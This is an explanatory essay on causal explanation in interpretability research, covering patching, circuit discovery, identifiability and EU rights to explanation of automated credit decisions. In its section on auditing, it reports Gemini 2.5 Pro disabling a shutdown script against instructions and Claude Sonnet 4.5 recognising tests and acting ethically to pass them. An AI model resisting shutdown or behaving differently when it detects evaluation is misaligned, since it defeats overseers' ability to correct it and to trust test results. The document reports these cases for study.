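|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Ablate the early layer | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Ablate it and hold the later layer fixed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

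The early layer appears to contribute only 0.5 points when measured by ablation alone, although it supplied 3 of the original 5. Holding the later layer at its original value during the ablation shows the full 3 points. Halpern's definition also allows other variables to be held at their original values, which is why the postcode counts as the cause in the program that checks postcodes first.

Both results are correct. The drop to 4.5 shows how well the model performs without the early layer, and the drop to 2 shows how much the original answer depended on that layer. The second experiment's drawback is that it forces the network into a combination of activations it would not normally produce.

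Compensation differs slightly from Ben's case, because his postcode and margin both added to his score, whereas the later layer added nothing until someone intervened. In both cases, an analyst who removes one thing at a time will underestimate its role.

### Patches that open an unused route

An intervention can also make something look important when it played no part in the decision. Researchers often patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, because a concept rarely has its own dedicated neuron. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such patches can change the output through a *dormant pathway*, a route the model wasn't using before the patch.

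A small change to Model 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the model also computes two numbers, a and b. a is −1 for postcode A and 1 for postcode B, but nothing later in the program uses it. b is 0 for every applicant, but a nonzero b would add 3b to the margin before the model compares the margin with 2. Ana's values for (a, b) are (−1, 0) and Ben's are (1, 0).

An analyst patches the direction in which a and b rise together. This changes Ana's a + b from −1 to Ben's value of 1 and leaves her a − b at −1, so she now has a = 0 and b = 1. Ana's margin of 1 gains 3 points, and the model approves her.

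The model still refuses Ana if the analyst copies both of Ben's numbers, which gives her (1, 0), or if she enters postcode B on the form. The partial patch makes it look as if the model refused her because of her postcode, but it does so by using the information in a to switch on b, which is 0 for every real applicant.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a published reply by Wu and colleagues, whose method searches for directions to patch. Wu and colleagues argue, among other things, that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. This is a good defence if the aim is to control a model, but a poor one if the aim is to explain why the model refused Ana, because the route through b had no effect on her refusal. Either copying the whole activation or editing the input would have exposed this problem.

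### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ben's case has no single cause, even though we understand it fully. A separate problem arises when a model may have only one mechanism but the evidence fits several. A question is *identifiable* if the available evidence allows only one answer.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether common standards of evidence identify a network's mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. If the inputs are 1 and 0, both algorithms output 1, but for different reasons.

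The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. There were about 536 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps in every swap, the test used in causal abstraction. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

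As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one labeled circuit.

The totals exaggerate how many truly different explanations there are. A circuit with one superfluous connection is counted separately from the same circuit without it, and the same algorithm is counted again if it appears in a different group of neurons. But two different algorithms passed the same test in the same network, so the test doesn't identify the algorithm.

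It is less clear how far this applies to large models. XOR has only four inputs (plus noise the researchers added), so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models perform far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

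### Alignments that fit any algorithm

The result of a swap test also depends on the *alignment* between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

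1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted alignment can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation, the alignment can identify the input from the activation and compute any variable the algorithm requires. After the swap, it can set the activation to one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

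The second assumption matters because Network Q, from the earlier addition example, stores only x and y + z in its middle layer. No alignment, however complicated, can recover x + y from those, so Q would still fail the swap test. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly preserve all the information, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments and tested them on new swaps. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers used a flexible alignment to match this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with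 random weights, which can't do the task.

This problem was less severe for simpler alignments. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignments, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect match only after training, while flexible ones fitted almost perfectly throughout, even before training.

On a task that compares pairs of inputs, however, none of the alignments could match an algorithm that first copies one input, and the scores stayed at around 50%. The researchers suspect that even their most flexible alignment wasn't flexible enough. The experiments therefore show that misleading alignments can be easy to learn, but not that researchers can learn one for every algorithm.

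### Ways to narrow the choice

**Restricting the alignment** is the most direct response to Sutter and colleagues. Allowing only linear alignments excludes many of the misleading matches, but it might also exclude real mechanisms, since Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small networks that do this, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable that way. Linear alignments therefore seem a reasonable default for language models, as long as researchers present the restriction as an assumption.

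Allowing only linear alignments doesn't fully solve the problem. The misleading patch to Ana's application followed a straight line, so a linear alignment would allow it. Méloux and colleagues' results don't depend on complicated alignments either, since they labeled individual neurons with simple logic gates. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one, because several can be equally small.

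Adding interventions can rule out explanations that fit the original evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. Both circuits are minimal and the components are interchangeable, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

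If we now set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B is unaffected by the change and wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. Further interventions can reduce the number of exact explanations but never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and even ten components can be ablated in 1,023 combinations.

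This identifies the mechanism, but it does not give each decision a single cause. When X is 1, A and B are each sufficient for the output and neither is necessary, as with Ben's postcode and margin.

**Accepting a set of explanations** is the remaining option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows instead of picking one. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison is not exact, because two circuits that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

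A set of circuits can still be informative. If every circuit that survives testing carries information about the postcode to the output, an auditor doesn't need to know which circuit is right to report that the model uses postcodes. But if a component appears in only half of the circuits, the auditor can't report that the model uses it without knowing which circuit is right.

### Whether anyone can verify a counterfactual about one prompt

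Even a complete set of explanations is of little use if nobody can check what the model would have done in a particular case. Joshi and colleagues doubt that anyone can without controlled supervision. To show what checking would require, they take a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had held the values it has for "The Colosseum is in". They would work out what else determined the output in the original run, replace the layer's values with those from the Colosseum prompt, and compute the new output with those other factors held fixed. Karimi and colleagues follow the same steps to calculate the effect of a pay rise.

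Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching carries out only the replacement. But the other factors are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers, so an analyst who has recorded these can complete the procedure by running the remaining layers. Rounding differences between runs can cause problems in practice, but an analyst can measure them by repeating the original run.

The Eiffel Tower question can be answered without an experiment. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, each layer depends only on the one before it, so replacing all of layer 5 makes the rest of the run identical to the Colosseum run. The model must then give its answer to the Colosseum prompt, presumably "Rome". This counterfactual is certain, but it doesn't show which part of layer 5 led to "Paris".

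To find out, an analyst has to replace something smaller, such as a direction labeled "city". If the answer changes to "Rome", the analyst has verified what this edit does on this prompt. It is harder to show that the model would have answered "Rome" if it had placed the tower in a different city. The direction might also carry the country or the language, and the edit could produce "Rome" whether or not it does.

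Joshi and colleagues are right that controlled supervision helps with this part of the problem. In their example, the sentiment and topic of the texts always change together. A method that learns from such texts can't separate the two, so an analyst needs examples in which one changes without the other.

They are also right that an analyst has to state what is held fixed. In the example of the compensating layer, "What would the score have been without the early layer?" has two correct answers, 4.5 and 2. A rerun can verify either, but it can't show which one the person asking had in mind.

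Random sampling creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose a chatbot approves a loan with probability 0.6, and an edit lowers this to 0.5. The program chooses by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, which was 0.55 in the original run. If the program assigns the lowest numbers to "approve", this draw gives an approval before the edit and a refusal after it. If it assigns the lowest numbers to "refuse", the draw gives an approval both times. Rerunning the program with the same random number gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on an arbitrary detail of the program. The change in probability from 0.6 to 0.5 is more informative.

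Model 3 has no randomness and no hidden layers, but a question about Ben can still be ambiguous. If we ask whether the model would have approved him if his finances had been worse, the answer is yes if "worse" means a margin of 1 and no if it means a margin of 0.

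## Whether a useful explanation has to be causal

The cause of a single decision can be hard to identify, and whether anyone needs to know it depends on what the explanation is for. A lender planning to use its model in another country wants to forecast how the model will behave there. An engineer who finds that the model relies on postcodes wants a change that will stop it. Ana, who wants to contest her refusal, needs to know what it depended on.

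### Forecasting from patterns that are not causes

A barometer helps people forecast rain without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for similar signs inside neural networks. They trained 270 small transformers to say whether a string of brackets is valid, using strings that fitted two different rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

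| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | valid | valid | Training |
| `((()` | invalid | invalid | Training |
| `))((` | valid | invalid | New data only |

Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, which it could do by following either rule. Some models accepted nearly all of the new strings, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them. A t-SNE map of the models' answers also showed an unexpected group of 18 one-layer models that accepted any new string starting with an opening bracket.

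Li and colleagues wanted to predict a model's behaviour on new strings by examining it only on familiar ones. In some models they found an attention head that, at the end of a string, separated positions where too many brackets had closed from those where they had not. Applying the nesting rule requires exactly this information. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

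They also compared forecasts for models they had set aside. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
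| Its number of layers and other settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a model was therefore useful mainly when nobody had trained other models with the same settings, because otherwise the settings alone gave a better forecast.

### A sign that works against its own rule

To find out whether the heads helped produce the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues ablated all of a model's heads by forcing them to attend equally to every earlier position. The result depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to the positions where too many brackets have closed. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads supported it. *Sign-matching* heads attend to those positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Models with these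 heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the heads suppress the rule even though they predict it.

Li and colleagues got this result by sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The most striking example of a sign working against its rule therefore depends on behaviour that a forecaster would not yet have seen.

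Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into questions such as "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The training sentences fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Some models had an early attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. The reported figures imply that 76% of these models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 40% of the others. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The presence of such a head therefore modestly predicted which rule a model followed, even though removing it had no detectable effect on the model's behaviour. Backup components could have hidden an effect by compensating for the missing head.

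In the bracket models, the effects of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effects on new strings (0.24). Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but its effects on new strings were often large. The correlation may be weak partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Even so, an engineer who removed a head because it seemed unnecessary in ordinary tests could change how the model handles unusual inputs.

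Li and colleagues say their result shows that prediction and causation can differ, not that they generally do. They defend forecasting as a goal in itself and note that other sciences also learn from correlations, such as the link between red hair and painkiller tolerance. That is reasonable, but a successful forecast doesn't explain an individual decision. If a model with a sign-matching head rejects `))((`, someone may have expected the rejection because of the head, but the model may have rejected the string in spite of it.

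### When causes forecast better

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they changed its prompts in ways that should not matter, such as adding typos or rephrasing a question.

Their most successful method uses interventions. One task is to complete sentences like the one about John giving Mary an apple. Earlier research suggests that models solve this partly by recording whether the right name came first or second. For a new sentence, the method works roughly as follows:

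1. Use sentences that the model completes correctly to find the activations that carry this record.
2. Run the new sentence and copy its record into several of those earlier sentences.
3. Check whether the model now names the person in the corresponding position of each earlier sentence. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

When the new sentences used names from another language, this forecast had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence in its answers. The method gave the best forecasts in eight of the ten changed settings. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, where simpler methods sometimes did as well or better.

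Some of the advantage comes from the method rather than the choice of causal activations. A fairer comparison is to train the same kind of probe on activations that carry a causal variable and on activations that don't. The causal activations gave better forecasts in seven of the ten settings. They scored 0.81 versus 0.54 with names from another language, for example, but 0.67 versus 0.75 with rephrased sentences. Huang and colleagues also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted poorly whether it would be correct. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it makes a mistake.

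The two studies are compatible because they forecast different things. Li and colleagues compared many models that had learned from the same strings, and showed that some patterns can forecast without being causes. If learning the nesting rule tends to produce a certain attention pattern, that pattern can indicate that another model has learned the rule, even if the model doesn't need the pattern. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model, and showed that causal features usually forecast better when the wording changes. A by-product may disappear under such a change, but an activation that the answer depends on stays relevant as long as the model solves the task in the same way.

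A lender moving its model to another country could therefore use any sign that predicts errors there. But a non-causal sign may stop predicting errors without warning, so the lender would have to keep checking it against actual outcomes.

### Repairing and auditing a model

An engineer who repairs a model needs to know what the change will do. This is a question about interventions, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Answering it may not require knowing how the model reached any particular decision.

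*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) argues that researchers should judge methods by what they achieve on concrete tasks. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which they say still seems far out of reach. They now recommend choosing a real goal (a "North Star") and then a *proxy task* that measures progress towards it on today's models. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first.

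Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognised a test for this.

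In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

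Both examples depend on interventions, one on activations and the other on a prompt. The pragmatic position therefore still relies on causes, although it does not require a complete mechanism. In the Gemini case, as with the aeroplane photographs, researchers noticed something, guessed a cause and tested the guess by changing the input.

Nanda and colleagues say they learned the value of proxy tasks from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on the trade-off between low reconstruction error and few active features, but learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing the features on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers that used a few of these features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

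Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, if the real goal were to recognise properly nested strings, accuracy on familiar strings would be a bad proxy, because models that only count brackets also score at least 99% on them.

Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy might diverge from the goal and to test on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, objects that they don't explain how a researcher would notice when a proxy stops tracking its goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*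 objects more generally to judging interpretability tools by a chosen metric.

An auditor's claim determines how many rival explanations they have to rule out. Subtracting the vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have revealed behaviour that the model's awareness of tests had hidden, or it may have made the model less careful in general. If auditors only want examples of misbehaviour to study, it matters little which of these happened. If they want to use the 8% to estimate how the model behaves with real users, they have to rule out a general loss of care, for instance by checking that other vectors of the same size don't have the same effect.

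Joshi and colleagues also accept that tasks differ in how precisely researchers must identify what is inside a model. Steering a model may require only a group of dimensions that carry related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from the rest. They are closer to Nanda and colleagues than the exchange suggests, because both tie the standard of evidence to a purpose. But Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance why success should carry over to new cases.

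### What a company must tell someone it has scored

People who contest a decision usually can't test the model, so they depend on what the law requires companies to tell them. In the European Union, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that these decisions include a credit score if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Dun & Bradstreet told a customer that it had given certain socio-demographic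 data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although an operator had refused her for poor credit.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman whose credit the company had assessed was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used in the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company still has to explain its system even if the system is complex. If the actual assessment differed from the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed, the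 company has to explain how it reached the actual one.

The words "actually applied" effectively mean that an explanation must be faithful to how the system worked. A plausible story about creditworthiness would not be enough if the system had worked differently.

The court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently clear to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is an example of an acceptable explanation, not a general requirement. It matches the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. For Ana, the explanation might be that one unit less debt would have led to an approval.

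A statement of the smallest change that would have reversed a loan refusal can be true and still leave out something important, such as the fact that a different postcode would also have reversed it. The court's requirement that people can understand which data a company used should prevent this omission, because the lender would have to disclose that it used postcodes.

The ruling does not seem to require anyone to trace a decision through a model's activations. Ana would be entitled to the same explanation whether Model 1 calculates a margin or a required income, since both versions use the same data to the same effect. But someone has to be able to check that the explanation is true. The court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person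 may see. A country may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. An authority that also had access to the scoring system could check what the lender had told Ana by editing her application.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

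Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Ana if a loan officer had refused her after reading a model's recommendation. Explaining the model's role would then raise a causal question about the whole procedure, namely whether the officer would have approved her if the model had recommended approval. But the article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and its phrase "main elements" is more open to interpretation than the court's wording.

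It is less clear when the right applies. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this law postponed the obligations until December 2027 for high-risk systems in the category that includes credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact date as 2 December.

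Article 86 may not be among the postponed provisions. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the original proposal, which delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the general application date is unchanged and only individual obligations and certain categories of system are delayed. If the adopted law kept the proposal's scope, Article 86's right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

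A lender could still object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no credit-scoring system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. This seems a serious argument, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Until a court settles the point, or until December 2027, someone in Ana's position would have a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

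### Whether a group or a map would be enough

Suppose the lender tells Ana that she belongs to a group of four similar applicants, all of whom it refused. She cannot learn from this which of her data the lender used or what she could dispute, because the statement is true under both Model 1 and Model 2. The ruling does not discuss clustering, but such a statement would almost certainly not meet its requirements. It would also be a poor account of the main elements of a decision under Article 86.

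A t-SNE map showing Ana's point among the other refusals would have the same weakness, and its distances could also mislead her. The GDPR's introductory text does recommend visualisation where appropriate, and a chart showing how the lender's decision changes with an applicant's debt could be a good explanation.

Group membership belongs in the explanation if the lender's system uses it. Suppose the system first sorts applicants into groups and then refuses everyone in one of them. Being in that group is then a step in the decision to refuse Ana, and an explanation that left it out would not describe the procedure the system used. But telling Ana only that she is in group 3 would not be enough. She would also need to know which of her data put her there, and it would help her to know what change in them would have put her in a group that the lender approves.

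## What it takes to get from a cluster to the cause of one decision

An analyst who has only the clusters can tell Ana that the lender refused everyone in her group. Finding the reasons for her own refusal takes seven further steps:

1. Fix the decision and the contrast case. Record the input, the output and any random numbers, and choose the case to compare them with. The contrast case supplies the values that later steps swap in.
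2. Turn the cluster into hypotheses. List every feature that differs between the groups, not just the one that gave the cluster its name. This produces candidate causes but no evidence for them.
3. Edit each candidate feature in this input and rerun the model. This gives the first evidence about what the decision depended on.
4. Find where inside the model the effect passes by patching activations. This can separate mechanisms that respond to the same edits in the same way.
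5. Test whether each factor is necessary and sufficient, first singly and then jointly. Joint tests reveal backups and combinations that single edits miss.
6. Repeat the tests on paraphrases and on a null model. Paraphrases show whether the explanation depends on the wording, and a null model shows whether the method would have produced an equally good explanation where there was nothing to find.
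7. Report the explanation with its scope and the rivals that survived.

### Ana under Model 3

Suppose the lender uses Model 3, which adds 3 points to the margin of applicants with postcode B and approves scores of at least 4. Ana scores 1. Ben, who has postcode B and a margin of 4, is the contrast case.

The clusters suggest postcode as the cause, but margin is also a candidate because everyone in postcode A has a margin of 1 and everyone in postcode B has a margin of 4. The table shows what three edits to Ana's form would do under Model 3 and four other rules that make the same decisions about the eight applicants.

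| Rule | Postcode B | Debt of 3 | Debt of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (margin of at least 2) | refuse | approve | approve |
| Model 2 (postcode B) | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Postcode B and a margin of at least 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Postcode B or a margin of at least 2 | approve | approve | approve |
| Model 3 | approve (score 4) | refuse (score 2) | approve (score 4) |

Each rule gives a different pattern, so the three edits together identify Model 3 among the five. An analyst who tried only the postcode would have seen an approval and might have concluded that the postcode alone was the cause. Without the test at a debt of 3, the fourth rule would also have fit the results, and under that rule Ana needs only one unit less debt for approval.

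Model 3 computes its score by adding two terms, the margin and the postcode points. These are 1 and 0 for Ana, and 4 and 3 for Ben. Copying either Ben's margin or his postcode points into Ana's run raises her score to 4 (4 + 0 or 1 + 3), so the model approves her. To check that the postcode has no other route to the decision, the analyst can enter postcode B on Ana's form while holding her postcode points at 0. Her score is then 1, and the model refuses her again.

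Ana's refusal therefore depended on both her postcode and her margin, which the clusters could not show. Each was necessary for the refusal, since replacing either with Ben's value reverses the decision. Either of Ben's values was enough for his approval. Changing both of Ana's values adds no information here, but under the third rule in the table it would be the only way to reverse the refusal.

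The analyst can't paraphrase a loan form but can change things that should not matter, such as the order of the entries. Model 1 doesn't use the postcode, so it can serve as a null model for it. The same edit leaves Model 1's refusal unchanged, so editing the form does not by itself produce approvals.

The analyst could then tell Ana, "The model refused you because you had both postcode A and a margin of only 1. Ben's postcode or Ben's margin would have been enough for approval." This explanation covers an income of 5 and the debts the analyst tried. An outsider who can't see the scores would also have to report another rule that fits the results, which approves anyone with postcode B or a margin of at least 4. That rule matches Model 3 on all three edits and explains Ana's refusal in the same way. The two differ for someone in postcode B whose debt equals their income, so entering postcode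 B and a debt of 5 on Ana's form would distinguish them.

### The cost of exact patching

Model 3 has two internal terms to patch, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 connections. According to Wu and Barez, exact patching takes two runs per connection, one patched and one unpatched, or about 773,000 runs for one prompt. The unpatched run is the same for every connection, so storing its result roughly halves the total. Repeating the search on nine paraphrases of the prompt makes the total ten times larger. Testing connections jointly would take far more runs, because there are about 75 billion pairs.

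Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, tested a version that averages gradients over five steps, regardless of how many connections the model has. In a test on GPT-2 Small, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that a plain gradient method took 66 seconds, while ACDC, which intervenes on the model to decide what belongs in the circuit, took 3,322 seconds. Both times include evaluating the result.

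### Recovering planted circuits

A fast method is no help if it picks the wrong connections, and checking this requires a model whose circuit someone already knows. One source is Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer. But most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, so a method might succeed there and fail on a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Their training penalises three things:

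- The network gives a wrong answer.
- Swapping an activation inside the planned circuit has a different effect from the matching swap in the original program.
- Swapping an activation outside the planned circuit changes the answer.

The third penalty was their addition. Without it, parts outside the circuit still affected the output.

On the 16 evaluation models, ACDC recovered the planted connections better than every other method except averaged gradients, which did about equally well. Plain gradients did poorly. Because the correct connections were known, this comparison was sharper than earlier tests against circuits that people had found by hand, which had not clearly separated ACDC from one of the methods it beat here.

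The models are tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on leading language models. That may be too strict. They noticed that the gradients in their models were unusually small, possibly because of the training, and these small gradients could have made plain gradients in particular perform worse as a method.

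Mueller and colleagues planted a circuit in one model for the sentences about Mary and John. They scored each method by its AUROC for ranking the planted connections above the others.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |
| Plain gradients | 0.73 |
| Gradients averaged over changes to activations | 0.81 |

Plain gradients did much better here than on InterpBench. Exact patching scored far below 0.5, which is surprising because the gradient methods are supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that it scores connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. But the gradient methods also score connections one at a time, and too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5. The result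 is weak evidence against exact patching because it comes from a single planted model and conflicts with ACDC's success on InterpBench. In GPT-2 Small itself, exact patching produced the most faithful circuits for the same kind of sentence.

### Finding a named variable

Step 4 sometimes requires finding a concept instead of a connection. Mueller and colleagues tested this with addition. A person would carry a 1 in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher has found the activations that store the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

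The best overall method learns which directions in the activations to swap by training on the proposed algorithm. At its best layer, it matched the carrying algorithm on 65% of swaps in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. It did better at finding where the models store the position of the right option in a science quiz, scoring 84% and 88%. Sparse autoencoder features worked no better than individual neurons. The low scores for carrying are ambiguous because nobody built that algorithm into the models. The method may have missed the carried digit, or the models may add in some other way.

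A later competition was based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. It also reports that non-linear methods improved the search for variables. That improvement is harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough alignment can match an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task.

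### Two measures that disagree

Researchers usually have to judge a circuit in a large model by its faithfulness, because they don't know the true circuit. *CircuitKIT* compares six search algorithms on the sentences about Mary and John. One produced a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score that contained none of the attention heads in the published circuit. The algorithm that found the most published heads, two thirds of them, produced a circuit with a faithfulness score of only 0.217. This was one task with one random seed, and the published circuit may be incomplete, but faithfulness and overlap with the published circuit clearly measure different things.

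Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether choosing the more faithful circuit also selects the one that behaves more like the model. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on how closely their output probabilities matched the model's and how well their answers held up on new prompts. Across four discovery methods and four language-model tasks, the circuit with the closer probability match had the worse answers on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

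The errors depended heavily on what replaced the signals outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues made alternatives to the published circuit for a task about comparing years by swapping some of its connections for others. When they used signals from another prompt as replacements, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs, and the average loss was 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. When they used zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the average loss was 25.5 points. They think the replacements disturb the parts that remain in the circuit. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 errors, which supports this explanation, though they had selected those errors for the test.

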